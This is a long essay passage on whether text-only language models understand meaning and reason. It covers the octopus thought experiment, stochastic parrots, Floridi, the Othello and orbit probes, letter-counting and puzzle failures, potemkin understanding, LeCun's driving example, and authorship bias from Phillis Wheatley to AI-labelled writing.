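In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to describe what a system trained only on text would be unable to do. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it notices which words tend to follow which, and eventually it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

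Bender and Koller thought the octopus could manage small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only offer something vague, like congratulations. Finally a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus's reply would reveal that it isn't B. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, its replies were no help.

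Later models can do these tasks. The blog essay *polly wants a better argument* points out that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult, and mentions a benchmark of practical questions, such as how to separate an egg white from its yolk with a water bottle. Today's chatbots can also suggest what to do about the bear, but many of them have trained on images as well as text, so the text-only models are a fairer test of what a model can learn from text alone.

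Bender and Koller's argument was supposed to hold for any amount of text. A defender might say that the octopus overheard only two people, whereas a language model has read countless instructions for building things. That difference makes the models' success less surprising, but it also means that the octopus failed because it had too little text, which conflicts with the argument's intended scope.

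Another of Bender and Koller's predictions is harder to check. They imagined training a system on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no record of what any of them does when it runs, and then asking it to run one. They expected it to fail. Current models can often work out what a short program will print, but people often post programs online next to their output, so these models don't meet the prediction's conditions.

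Their main conclusion does not depend on any of these tasks. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually involves something outside language. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that a system that handles only the expressions fails to understand by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) adds that nothing follows from the argument alone about how models will behave on tasks that take place entirely in language. The octopus story did include predictions, and the ones about the catapult and the bear were wrong. Those errors do not refute the claim about meaning, but a model's failures cannot support it either.

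Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "meaning". The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which is how it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Chalmers would use one word for meaning as reference alone and another for meaning that includes sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if meaning is only reference, a text-only model's representations have none, unless they acquire it indirectly. One can argue that they have some if meaning also includes sense.

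### What the stochastic parrots paper was about

The best-known name for the objection, "stochastic parrot", comes from a paper with a much wider subject. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big a language model is too big. They argued that the environmental harm and financial cost of training fall hardest on marginalised communities, who are least likely to benefit. They also argued that internet text overrepresents dominant viewpoints and encodes biases, and that very large datasets are hard to document. They recommended weighing the environmental harm and financial cost first and curating the data carefully.

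The parrot comparison comes from a passage that describes a language model as stitching together bits of language "without any reference to meaning". Bender and colleagues worried that readers would see fluent text and assume that something had understood it. Gilestro considers the description reasonable for the models of the time, such as GPT-2, and objects only to people who still apply it. Bender and colleagues' points about cost, bias and documentation would hold however intelligent the models were.

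People have since lost track of the phrase's connection to the paper. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) credits the phrase to one study and the criticism of bias and costs to another, although both come from this paper. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, has narrowed the claim. According to the blog post *hunting undead stochastic parrots*, she now says that "AI systems", as distinct from the language models inside them, do not count as stochastic parrots. This is close to Lin's distinction between a model and the system around it.

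Bender has not softened her position. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna write in their 2025 book, quoted in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". In an El Español interview of 7 November 2026, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that people imagine a mind behind a text because human writers draw on context and knowledge, but that there is no mind behind a chatbot's text. She also blamed companies for encouraging the illusion, for example by having chatbots say "I", and suggested saying that we enter text into ChatGPT instead of that we talk to it.

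Her account of why people see a mind in text is plausible, since even ELIZA persuaded some of Jones and Bergen's judges that it was human. But her account explains why people would see a mind whether or not there was one, so it isn't evidence that there isn't one.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that performing a task that people associate with intelligence, even flawlessly, does not make a system intelligent. If they mean a single task, few people would disagree, and the chess computer Deep Blue is a good example. If they mean any number of tasks, no performance could count against their view, and they would have to say what other evidence could.

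They quote useful advice that Drew McDermott gave in 1976. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what has to be shown, so McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether one can convince anybody that it implements some part of understanding. This is a fair demand, and it leaves open the possibility that someone will succeed.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

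The philosopher Luciano Floridi grants language models more than Bender does. He thinks that AI is a new kind of agency, able to get things done in the world, but that it has no intelligence at all. In 2023 he wrote that language models can process text in a way that is often indistinguishable from human output "while lacking any intelligence, understanding or cognitive ability". Gilestro reconstructs the argument from Floridi's own formulations:

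1. Intelligence requires processing meanings.
2. Language models work statistically on the formal structure of texts, not on their meaning.
3. Therefore, language models lack intelligence.

Gilestro objects that once someone accepts both premises, nothing a model does could affect the conclusion. This is true of every valid argument, so it can't be a fault by itself. For example, if vegetarian soup contains no meat and this soup contains beef stock, then this soup isn't vegetarian. That conclusion also follows from a definition and a description, but anyone who doubts it can check whether the soup contains beef stock.

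Gilestro's better point is that Floridi does not say how to check the second premise. The premise could mean that a model's calculations operate on tokens. This is true, but it does not support the conclusion, because brains operate on electrical and chemical signals and people still process meanings. The premise could also mean that nothing in those calculations keeps track of what a text is about, which would support the conclusion but needs evidence.

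Floridi offered some evidence in 2023, citing the models' brittleness, their failures at simple mathematics, and their inability to pass the Turing test. Models have since passed Jones and Bergen's version of that test and proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove. By 2025 he was calling the experience of reading a model's output "semantic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. Someone who sees a face in a cloud can check whether it is really there by looking from another angle or waiting for the cloud to change shape, but on Gilestro's reading, Floridi never describes an observation that would show that a model's output really had meaning.

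So Gilestro is right that Floridi's conclusion, as it stands, merely follows from his definitions. Gilestro would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender specified a finding about behaviour or mechanism that would count as processing meaning.

### A network that learned the Othello board

One such finding would be that a network trained only to predict symbols had learned to represent what the symbols are about. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, tested for this using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole position.

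The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million computer-generated games. Each game was a list of the squares played, in order. The model never saw a board or the rules, and its only task was to predict the next square. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves, trained another copy without any games that began with it, and tested that copy on those games. Only 0.02% of its predictions were illegal.

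They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to classify each square as empty, black or white from the model's internal activity. The probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. A probe trained on a model with random weights misclassified about a quarter of them.

This doesn't prove that the model used the information, because the probe might have found something that played no part in the predictions. So the researchers altered the model's activity until the probe's output changed to a disc of the other colour, then checked which moves the model treated as legal. If the model relied on its internal board, these moves should match the altered position. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

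Gilestro describes similar results elsewhere. A model trained on written chess games internally represented the current position and an estimate of the players' skill. Researchers recovered the latitude and longitude of cities from general language models that had never been shown a map. They also found that another network, which learned to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, switched from memorised answers to a method based on trigonometry.

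The Othello result shows that training on symbols alone can teach a network something about what the symbols describe, and it answers part of the octopus argument. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses whether a model might represent the world by having internal states arranged like the things they stand for, as the points on a map are arranged like towns. The Othello model has such an arrangement. But no amount of writing completely determines what coconuts are like, in the way that a list of moves determines an Othello position. Gilestro also allows that a network could develop an internal board because it is useful for prediction, without understanding anything in a richer sense.

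### A network that learned orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got the opposite result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model of the same general type to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for over 99.9% of the variation in the positions of planets that were not in its training data.

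In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler could also predict the planets' movements well, without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later explained their orbits with a law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law explains falling apples and the tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether their model could only predict orbits, as Kepler could, or had also learned a general law like Newton's.

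The researchers then trained the model a little further, this time to report the force on a planet. A model that had been using something like Newton's law should learn this easily, because it would already have the force or the quantities needed to calculate it. This model did poorly. When the researchers searched for a simple formula that fitted its answers, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. The model had apparently learned various shortcuts for predicting orbits that would not carry over to other problems, such as the fall of an apple.

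They also applied their method to Othello. Their models sometimes reconstructed a position incorrectly but still got the legal moves right. This qualifies Li's result, since a network that predicts legal moves may learn only as much about the board as it needs to. Similarly, the orbit model may not have needed to learn gravity to predict orbits.

Both networks were trained only to predict the next item in a sequence. One developed an internal board and used it, while the other did not find the law behind its data, and nobody could have told from the training objective which network had done which. Either experiment could have had the opposite result: the Othello probe might have done no better on the trained network than on one with random weights, and the formula search might have returned Newton's law. Neither network is a large general language model, so a sceptic and an enthusiast would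 both need to repeat this kind of test for the ability they disagree about.

### Two conditions a sceptic could state

Someone making the best version of the objection would accept all these results and name something else that a model lacks. Gilestro lists seven candidates, two of which would make Floridi's second premise specific enough that evidence could count for or against it.

One proposed condition for meaning is grounding, a causal connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for, through perception and action. On this view, the word "coconut" means something to a person partly because coconuts have affected that person, or at least someone who passed the word on. A text-only model has only the words. A robot would meet the condition if its camera detected coconuts, the internal state that produces the word "coconut" responded to them, and it could fetch one on request. A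 sceptic who relies on grounding should therefore accept that the word means something to such a robot, and say in advance how reliable the robot has to be.

Researchers can also test whether grounding matters for intelligence. If it does, a model trained on text and video should clearly outperform an equally large text-only model on physical problems that people rarely write about, such as whether an oddly shaped pile of kitchenware will fall over. If the two did equally well, grounding might still be necessary for reference, but it would be hard to argue that this kind of problem-solving depends on it. People blind from birth are a useful comparison, because they learn from other people that red is closer to orange than to blue, and nobody thinks them less intelligent for learning it that way.

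The other condition is taking part in social practices. On this view, understanding a promise means being someone who makes and keeps promises, accepts correction and answers for failures, and reading about promises is not enough. Some of this is easy to test. A researcher could have an AI agent promise on Monday to deliver a figure on Friday, make the figure unavailable on Wednesday, and see whether the agent warns anyone. The researcher could also correct the agent once and check whether it repeats the mistake the following week. Lin notes that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so an agent without a separate memory will probably fail both tests, though an agent with one might pass.

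Answering for failures is different because it depends partly on other people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin cites, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The tribunal held the airline liable and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible for itself. The ruling isn't evidence about whether the chatbot understood the question, since a court wouldn't order a six-year-old to pay either, and six-year-olds understand many questions.

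## Strange mistakes as evidence of fake reasoning

The Air Canada chatbot made a mistake that a new employee might make. Other mistakes seem to reveal a machine's lack of intelligence because no sensible person would make them, and people often conclude that its good answers must be fake too. They are applying an informal test, that nothing really intelligent would make such a mistake, but the test doesn't specify which mistakes count or how many a system may make. People also make some very odd mistakes.

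### The r's in "strawberry"

In 2024 people liked to ask chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry". Most chatbots answered two, according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). The usual explanation is that language models receive tokens, not letters. "Strawberry" may reach the model as three numbers, one each for "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model can count the r's only if training has taught it how many each piece contains. As *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) points out, a model that hasn't learned how many r's are in "str" will make a mistake at the first token.

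The *Primer* also reports that GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly if the user first asked them to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list. Listing the letters puts them into the text separately, where the model can use them.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) disputes the usual explanation. The models it tested made most of their errors on letters that occur more than once in a word, which suggests that they had trouble with the counting itself. But one of the causes it considers is that a model may not register both r's in "berry", which would also be a token problem.

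People make similar mistakes for similar reasons. Someone counting the f's in a sentence will often miss the ones in "of", because practised readers take in short words whole. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), a paper about letter-counting errors, splits "strawberry" into the tokens "str", "raw" and "berry", which together contain four r's instead of three. This slip isn't good evidence that its authors can't count.

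The question soon stopped working as a test. By November 2025 leading models answered it correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they made mistakes on small variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, and presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The wrong answer in 2024 probably had a lot to do with how the models received text, and the right answer a year later may only show that they had learned the answer. Made-up words would make a better test, since no developer can train a model on all of them.

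### Apple's four puzzles

A team at Apple looked for failures that had nothing to do with spelling. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that developers have trained to write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles instead of mathematics exams because models may have met the exam questions in training, and because adding pieces makes a puzzle harder without changing its rules. There were four:

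- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a halfway house. Only one disk moves at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
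- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk towers and almost none of the nine-disk ones. Models mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

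Two other results were stranger. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less working as the puzzles grew, although they had plenty of room to write more. They also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when given the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

A sudden collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence of fake reasoning than it looks. Suppose a solver knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi perfectly but gets 1% of moves wrong by accident. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the chance of a perfect answer drops very quickly.

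| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that real reasoning should decline gradually as puzzles get harder, whereas pattern matching should collapse abruptly. But the formula behind this table, which the paper also gives, predicts an abrupt collapse for anyone who makes occasional slips.

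A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all of Apple's results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time. If that means 95% of the time, it made about one mistake in 600 moves. At that rate, it would solve about two thirds of the eight-disk towers, but models typically went wrong on eight disks after about 40 moves. The larger puzzle must have made each move harder to get right, even though the rule for choosing it was the same.

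### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which the model Claude Opus wrote. The most damaging point was that Apple's team had marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. The team had used a boat that holds three, which can't get six or more pairs across.

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test partly measured how much a model could write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most 12 disks, but the original experiments used more. Some models stopped partway with remarks like "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In a few trials, Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

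Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the towers above 12 disks and the crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that their main results survived, because models already collapsed at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and at three pairs, which is solvable. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. Shojaee and colleagues also argued that solutions to these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so writing a program that solves one shows little about reasoning. They compared this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. That is a fair reason to forbid programs, but without them the test mostly measures how well a model carries out a long procedure by hand, which people can be bad at even when they understand the procedure.

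Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both complaints with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks, so length was not the whole problem. On River Crossing, it reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over in turn, repeating the same step for 197 trips. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which takes far fewer trips but more planning.

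### Performance and competence

Since the 1960s, linguists and psychologists have distinguished competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is very tired may garble a sentence without having lost any grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine's odd mistake may show that it lacks an ability, or only that something about the test got in the way. He recommended making the conditions comparable by giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

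The distinction between competence and performance can also become an excuse. When the horse Hans gave a wrong answer, his admirers said he was being stubborn, implying that he could answer correctly but chose not to. Anyone who defends a machine this way should name a change in the conditions that would let it show the ability, and then try that change.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) separated failed attempts at the Tower of Hanoi from cases in which the model stopped and stated that the task was too long for it. Stopping accounted for 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek-R1, the models that Apple's team had studied most closely, but only 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then trained a model further on solutions without such statements, which more than halved its tendency to stop and improved its accuracy more than training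 on correct solutions in general did. Some of the failures in Apple's experiments were probably also cases of stopping early. But those models might have failed even if they had continued, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually failed without stopping early.

Support during the task also makes a large difference. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the method for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, supplying only the current position. A program compared several answers, and where they disagreed it had the model work out eight moves ahead before choosing. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, or 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models Apple tested had collapsed at about four of each colour. The program kept track of the position and compared answers, much as a person might with a pencil, but had no information about which moves were right.

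Results from 2026 for models without such help are mixed. Utsho and colleagues gave six models nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of them overall and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, but GPT-5 Pro failed the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. Almost every model failed almost every Sudoku. Stronger models have appeared since. In Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, those two models did best at a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words. The models could undo moves and look at the board again, as human players can.

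### Giving people the same test

Shojaee and colleagues did not report how well people do on their puzzles. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, which defends their paper, concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks, but argues that AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible goal, but it doesn't test whether a machine reasons, because people who make mistakes with eight disks can reason. A fair comparison would require people to write out all 255 moves without disks or a diagram, and would fail them for a single mistake. I would expect most of them to fail and many to give up.

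Models do much worse than people in some fair comparisons. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave people and models the same 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, barely more than the 2.4% that GPT-5.5 scored without seeing the pictures. Three people is a small sample, but the lowest of them scored 94%, so testing more people is unlikely to close the gap. These models are bad at such tasks, which is a good reason not to trust them with a picture, but it doesn't show that Fable 5's reasoning is fake when it solves a problem in text.

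Strange mistakes also don't reliably show which of two systems is weaker. *BrainBench* (2026) is a set of common-sense trick questions. On those that depend on a negation or an exception, the small, older GPT-4o Mini got 73% right and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning got 47%, although the older model did far worse on many other kinds. Someone who judged the two by their silliest mistakes could rank either one higher, depending on which questions they asked.

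### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) replaced the folk test with an exact definition of fake understanding. The name comes from Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it did not.

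Mancoridis and colleagues base their definition on how exams work for people. A student who wrongly believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way. Because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, an examiner can choose a few questions that nobody with one of those misunderstandings would get entirely right. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone.

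More formally, an interpretation *f* of a concept sorts every possible example or statement into valid and invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if the only interpretation a person might hold that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is *f*\* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* but differs elsewhere. Such a model passes the questions that would show understanding in a person but still gets the concept wrong.

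The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they did, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They also wrongly answered about 27% of the yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example. The researchers report this as 0.55 because they scale the rate so that guessing scores 1.

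They also asked each model to judge examples it had produced. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Such contradictions are harder to explain as a consistent misunderstanding of the concept, which would produce the same mistake both times.

The main weakness is that nobody measured how often people fail in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not set people the same tasks. A definition is also a doubtful keystone, because students can learn one "parrot fashion" and be unable to use it, which is why Turing's oral examination exists. The researchers partly answered this by also requiring several correct yes-or-no answers before crediting a model with passing the keystone. With that requirement, performance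 on further questions improved only modestly.

The definition also holds models to a stricter standard than people. If a person passes the keystone and then misapplies the concept, the questions were not a keystone, whereas a model that does the same has potemkin understanding. A single wrong answer is enough, even if it is a slip. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck is said to have once offered 57 as an example of a prime number, although it is 3 × 19, and he certainly understood primes. Giving students the same 32 concepts, keeping the students who define them correctly, and comparing their error rate with the models' would fix both problems. If the students got 5% of the tasks wrong, the models' 40% would be strong evidence of a real difference, but if they got 35% wrong, there would be little difference to explain. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so current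 ones would need testing as well.

### LeCun's teenage driver

Yann LeCun's objection to current AI concerns a gap between what machines can and cannot do, rather than a wrong answer. On 22 November 2026 he replied to Elon Musk, who had taken the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do "with no prior training", and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

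The driving example combines a test of skill with a test of learning speed. Level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, means driving without human help wherever and whenever a human driver could, however long the system took to learn. The 20 hours concern the speed of learning. A car could reach level 5 after billions of hours of data and still fail the test of learning speed. A newly licensed teenager might not reach level 5, since they would struggle on an icy mountain road.

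One user objected that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. That is true, but on balance it supports LeCun's point, because 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 100,000 hours, at least 10,000 times less than the billions he mentions. Another user pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and called them superhuman, but how well the cars drive doesn't show how quickly a machine learns.

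In a fair test of learning speed, a system that could have had any training except in driving would get 20 hours of practice with an instructor. The system would then take an ordinary driving test in a town where it had not practised, and would pass if it did as well as teenagers with the same amount of practice. Some people fail after far more than 20 hours, and blind people cannot take the test, but nobody considers either group unintelligent for that reason. A cat would fail too, and LeCun has ranked cats above current AI, so by his own standards learning to drive can't be necessary for intelligence.

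The household example needs similar changes, because an eight-year-old has had eight years of practice with objects and instructions. A tester could have a robot try ten chores, such as clearing a table or finding a clean towel, in 20 homes it had never entered, with the average eight-year-old's score as the pass mark. A person paralysed from the neck down would also fail this test. To learn whether a machine fails because of its hands or its planning, the tester could let both the person and the model direct a human helper by voice, using a camera to see the room. If the model did as well as the person, the remaining problem would be robotics.

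These tests are stronger evidence against Musk's claim than against the claim that machines are intelligent. If superintelligence means doing better than people at everything, a machine that can't clear a table isn't superintelligent, even if it has proved theorems. But people who are brilliant at mathematics can be hopeless in a kitchen, so failing at chores would not show that the machine's mathematics is fake. A third user told LeCun that he sounded like someone in 2024 mocking ChatGPT over "strawberry". The comparison is a little unfair, because a developer can teach a model the answer to a question about one word but can't teach it the layout of every kitchen.

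## Identical work judged by who made it

People judge a work by who they think made it as well as by faults in the work itself, such as a wrong answer about "strawberry". The same poem or argument can therefore seem better or worse under a different name. Some people judged the poet Phillis Wheatley's work this way in the eighteenth century. Some doubted that an enslaved African woman had written her poems, and others accepted that she had but denied that they were real poetry.

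### Phillis Wheatley and her judges

Slave traders brought Phillis Wheatley from West Africa to Boston in 1761, when she was seven or eight, and the tailor John Wheatley bought her. The family educated her, and by her early teens she was writing accomplished verse in the style of the day. In 1772 a sea captain took her manuscript to London and failed to sell it. Brooks (2010), in *Our Phillis, Ourselves*, quotes a Boston merchant's explanation that people there did not believe a black person had written it.

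That October, eighteen prominent Bostonians, including Governor Thomas Hutchinson and John Hancock, signed a statement saying they believed the poems were hers. The statement appeared at the front of her book in 1773. *Phillis' Lost Girlhood* quotes the reason printed with it, which was that people who had seen the manuscript expected many readers to suspect that somebody else had written the poems.

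Many writers add that the eighteen men first summoned Wheatley to an oral examination, and Gilestro repeats this as fact. The story comes from the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. In the best-known version, *Phillis Wheatley on Trial* (2003), Gates describes the meeting but admits that its details are lost and that he has "often imagined" how it happened.

Brooks found no record of any such meeting. The signers wrote only that Wheatley "has been examined by some of the best Judges", and an advertisement for her poems had made nearly the same claim eight months earlier. The only known dated copy of their statement is from 28 October 1772, when Hancock was chairing an emergency town meeting. Brooks thinks that Wheatley or a friend collected the signatures around the town meeting, which fits the merchant's remark that she "had a paper drawn up & signd". The history blog Boston 1775 (2011)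 adds that none of the signers is known to have described an examination, though many of them left plenty of papers.

So the eighteen men probably never questioned her as a group. Someone else may have questioned her before the advertisement appeared, but nobody recorded who did or what they asked. Gilestro also writes that Boston printers turned her down because they did not believe she was the author, but the documented disbelief was in London. Another post on Boston 1775 points out that Boston printers had already published her poems, usually under her name, and that researchers have yet to find a Bostonian who doubted her authorship.

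A test could settle whether Wheatley wrote the poems. Thomas Wooldridge, an English visitor, tried one that autumn. By his own account, he asked whether she could write on any subject and suggested the Earl of Dartmouth's recent appointment as secretary of state for the colonies. She drafted a poem and a letter on the spot. If somebody else had been writing her poems, she would probably have failed.

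Even people who accepted that Phillis Wheatley wrote her poems could still dispute their quality. An anonymous reviewer called them "merely imitative" and added that "most of those people have a turn for imitation" but little for invention. A critic could support the first remark by comparing her lines with those of Alexander Pope, whom she admired. But many poets in England were also imitating Pope, so the critic would have to compare their lines with his too. The reviewer instead attributed her supposed lack of invention to her race.

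Thomas Jefferson was harsher in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785): "Religion, indeed, has produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet." Gilestro considers this a perfect example of what he calls the mimicry trap, in which people admit that a performance is good but deny any real intelligence behind it. He says Jefferson did not argue that the poems were technically deficient. But Jefferson also called them "below the dignity of criticism", meaning they were too bad to be worth reviewing. He did not quote a bad line or explain what would have made her a poet, but he was denying that the performance was good, so the anonymous reviewer fits Gilestro's description better.

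Some of Jefferson's contemporaries responded by asking for comparisons. In 1792 the American writer Gilbert Imlay quoted some of Wheatley's verses and asked which white person on the continent had written more beautiful lines. Samuel Stanhope Smith, president of what is now Princeton University, later asked how many slaveholders could have written poems as good as hers. Anyone could have turned Smith's question into a well-defined test by collecting poems from Wheatley and from slaveholders, removing the names, and asking readers to rank them, and the results could have contradicted Jefferson's verdict.

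Wheatley's case resembles that of machines only in that people may decide beforehand what a maker is capable of and then judge the work accordingly. Wheatley was a human being whom other people enslaved, and claims that Africans were intellectually inferior helped them justify it. Nobody has done anything comparable to a chatbot, as Gilestro also says.

### The same words under another name

Experimenters can measure this by showing everyone the same work but telling them different things about who made it. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, did so with nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. The researchers told some participants that a human professional had written the slogans and the others that an AI had.

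People gave the slogans lower ratings when they thought an AI had written them. They also found the task less meaningful, but only by 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one told that a human professional wrote the slogans would report more meaning only about 52% of the time. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to suggest a slogan. About a quarter did, but the AI label reduced that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%, mostly because of the Dutch participants. Nikolova and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an AI label made people put more effort into a reading task, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

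Another team ran sixteen online experiments on creative writing by ChatGPT. In the first, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems and rated its quality, its creativity and how much they enjoyed it. All three ratings were lower when readers thought ChatGPT had written the poem than when they thought a poet had. In the second, with 2,755 readers of poems and prose, the ChatGPT label reliably reduced only enjoyment. In the third, 2,753 people read short stories, and the label reduced all three ratings. The supposed human author in that experiment was a participant in an earlier study, so the lower ratings were not just a preference for professionals. With samples this large, even a small penalty can be statistically significant.

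The researchers also asked how much effort each story seemed to have taken. After they adjusted for the answers, the AI label no longer lowered the ratings. Readers may have rated the AI-labeled stories lower because they seemed easy to write, but people who dislike a story may also assume it took little work. In a later experiment with 2,739 people, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens instead of humans.

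Labels saying who wrote a text don't always have much effect on how people judge it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had 641 people rate advice for a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 for quality and the human advice 3.58. Labelling GPT-4's advice as AI-written instead of human-written lowered its rating from 4.13 to 3.91, but the overall effect of the labels was too small to meet the researchers' standard for significance. Labels also had little effect in a second experiment with 500 people. However, the researchers had picked the advice that sounded most human, and people might react more strongly to a label on text that sounds machine-written.

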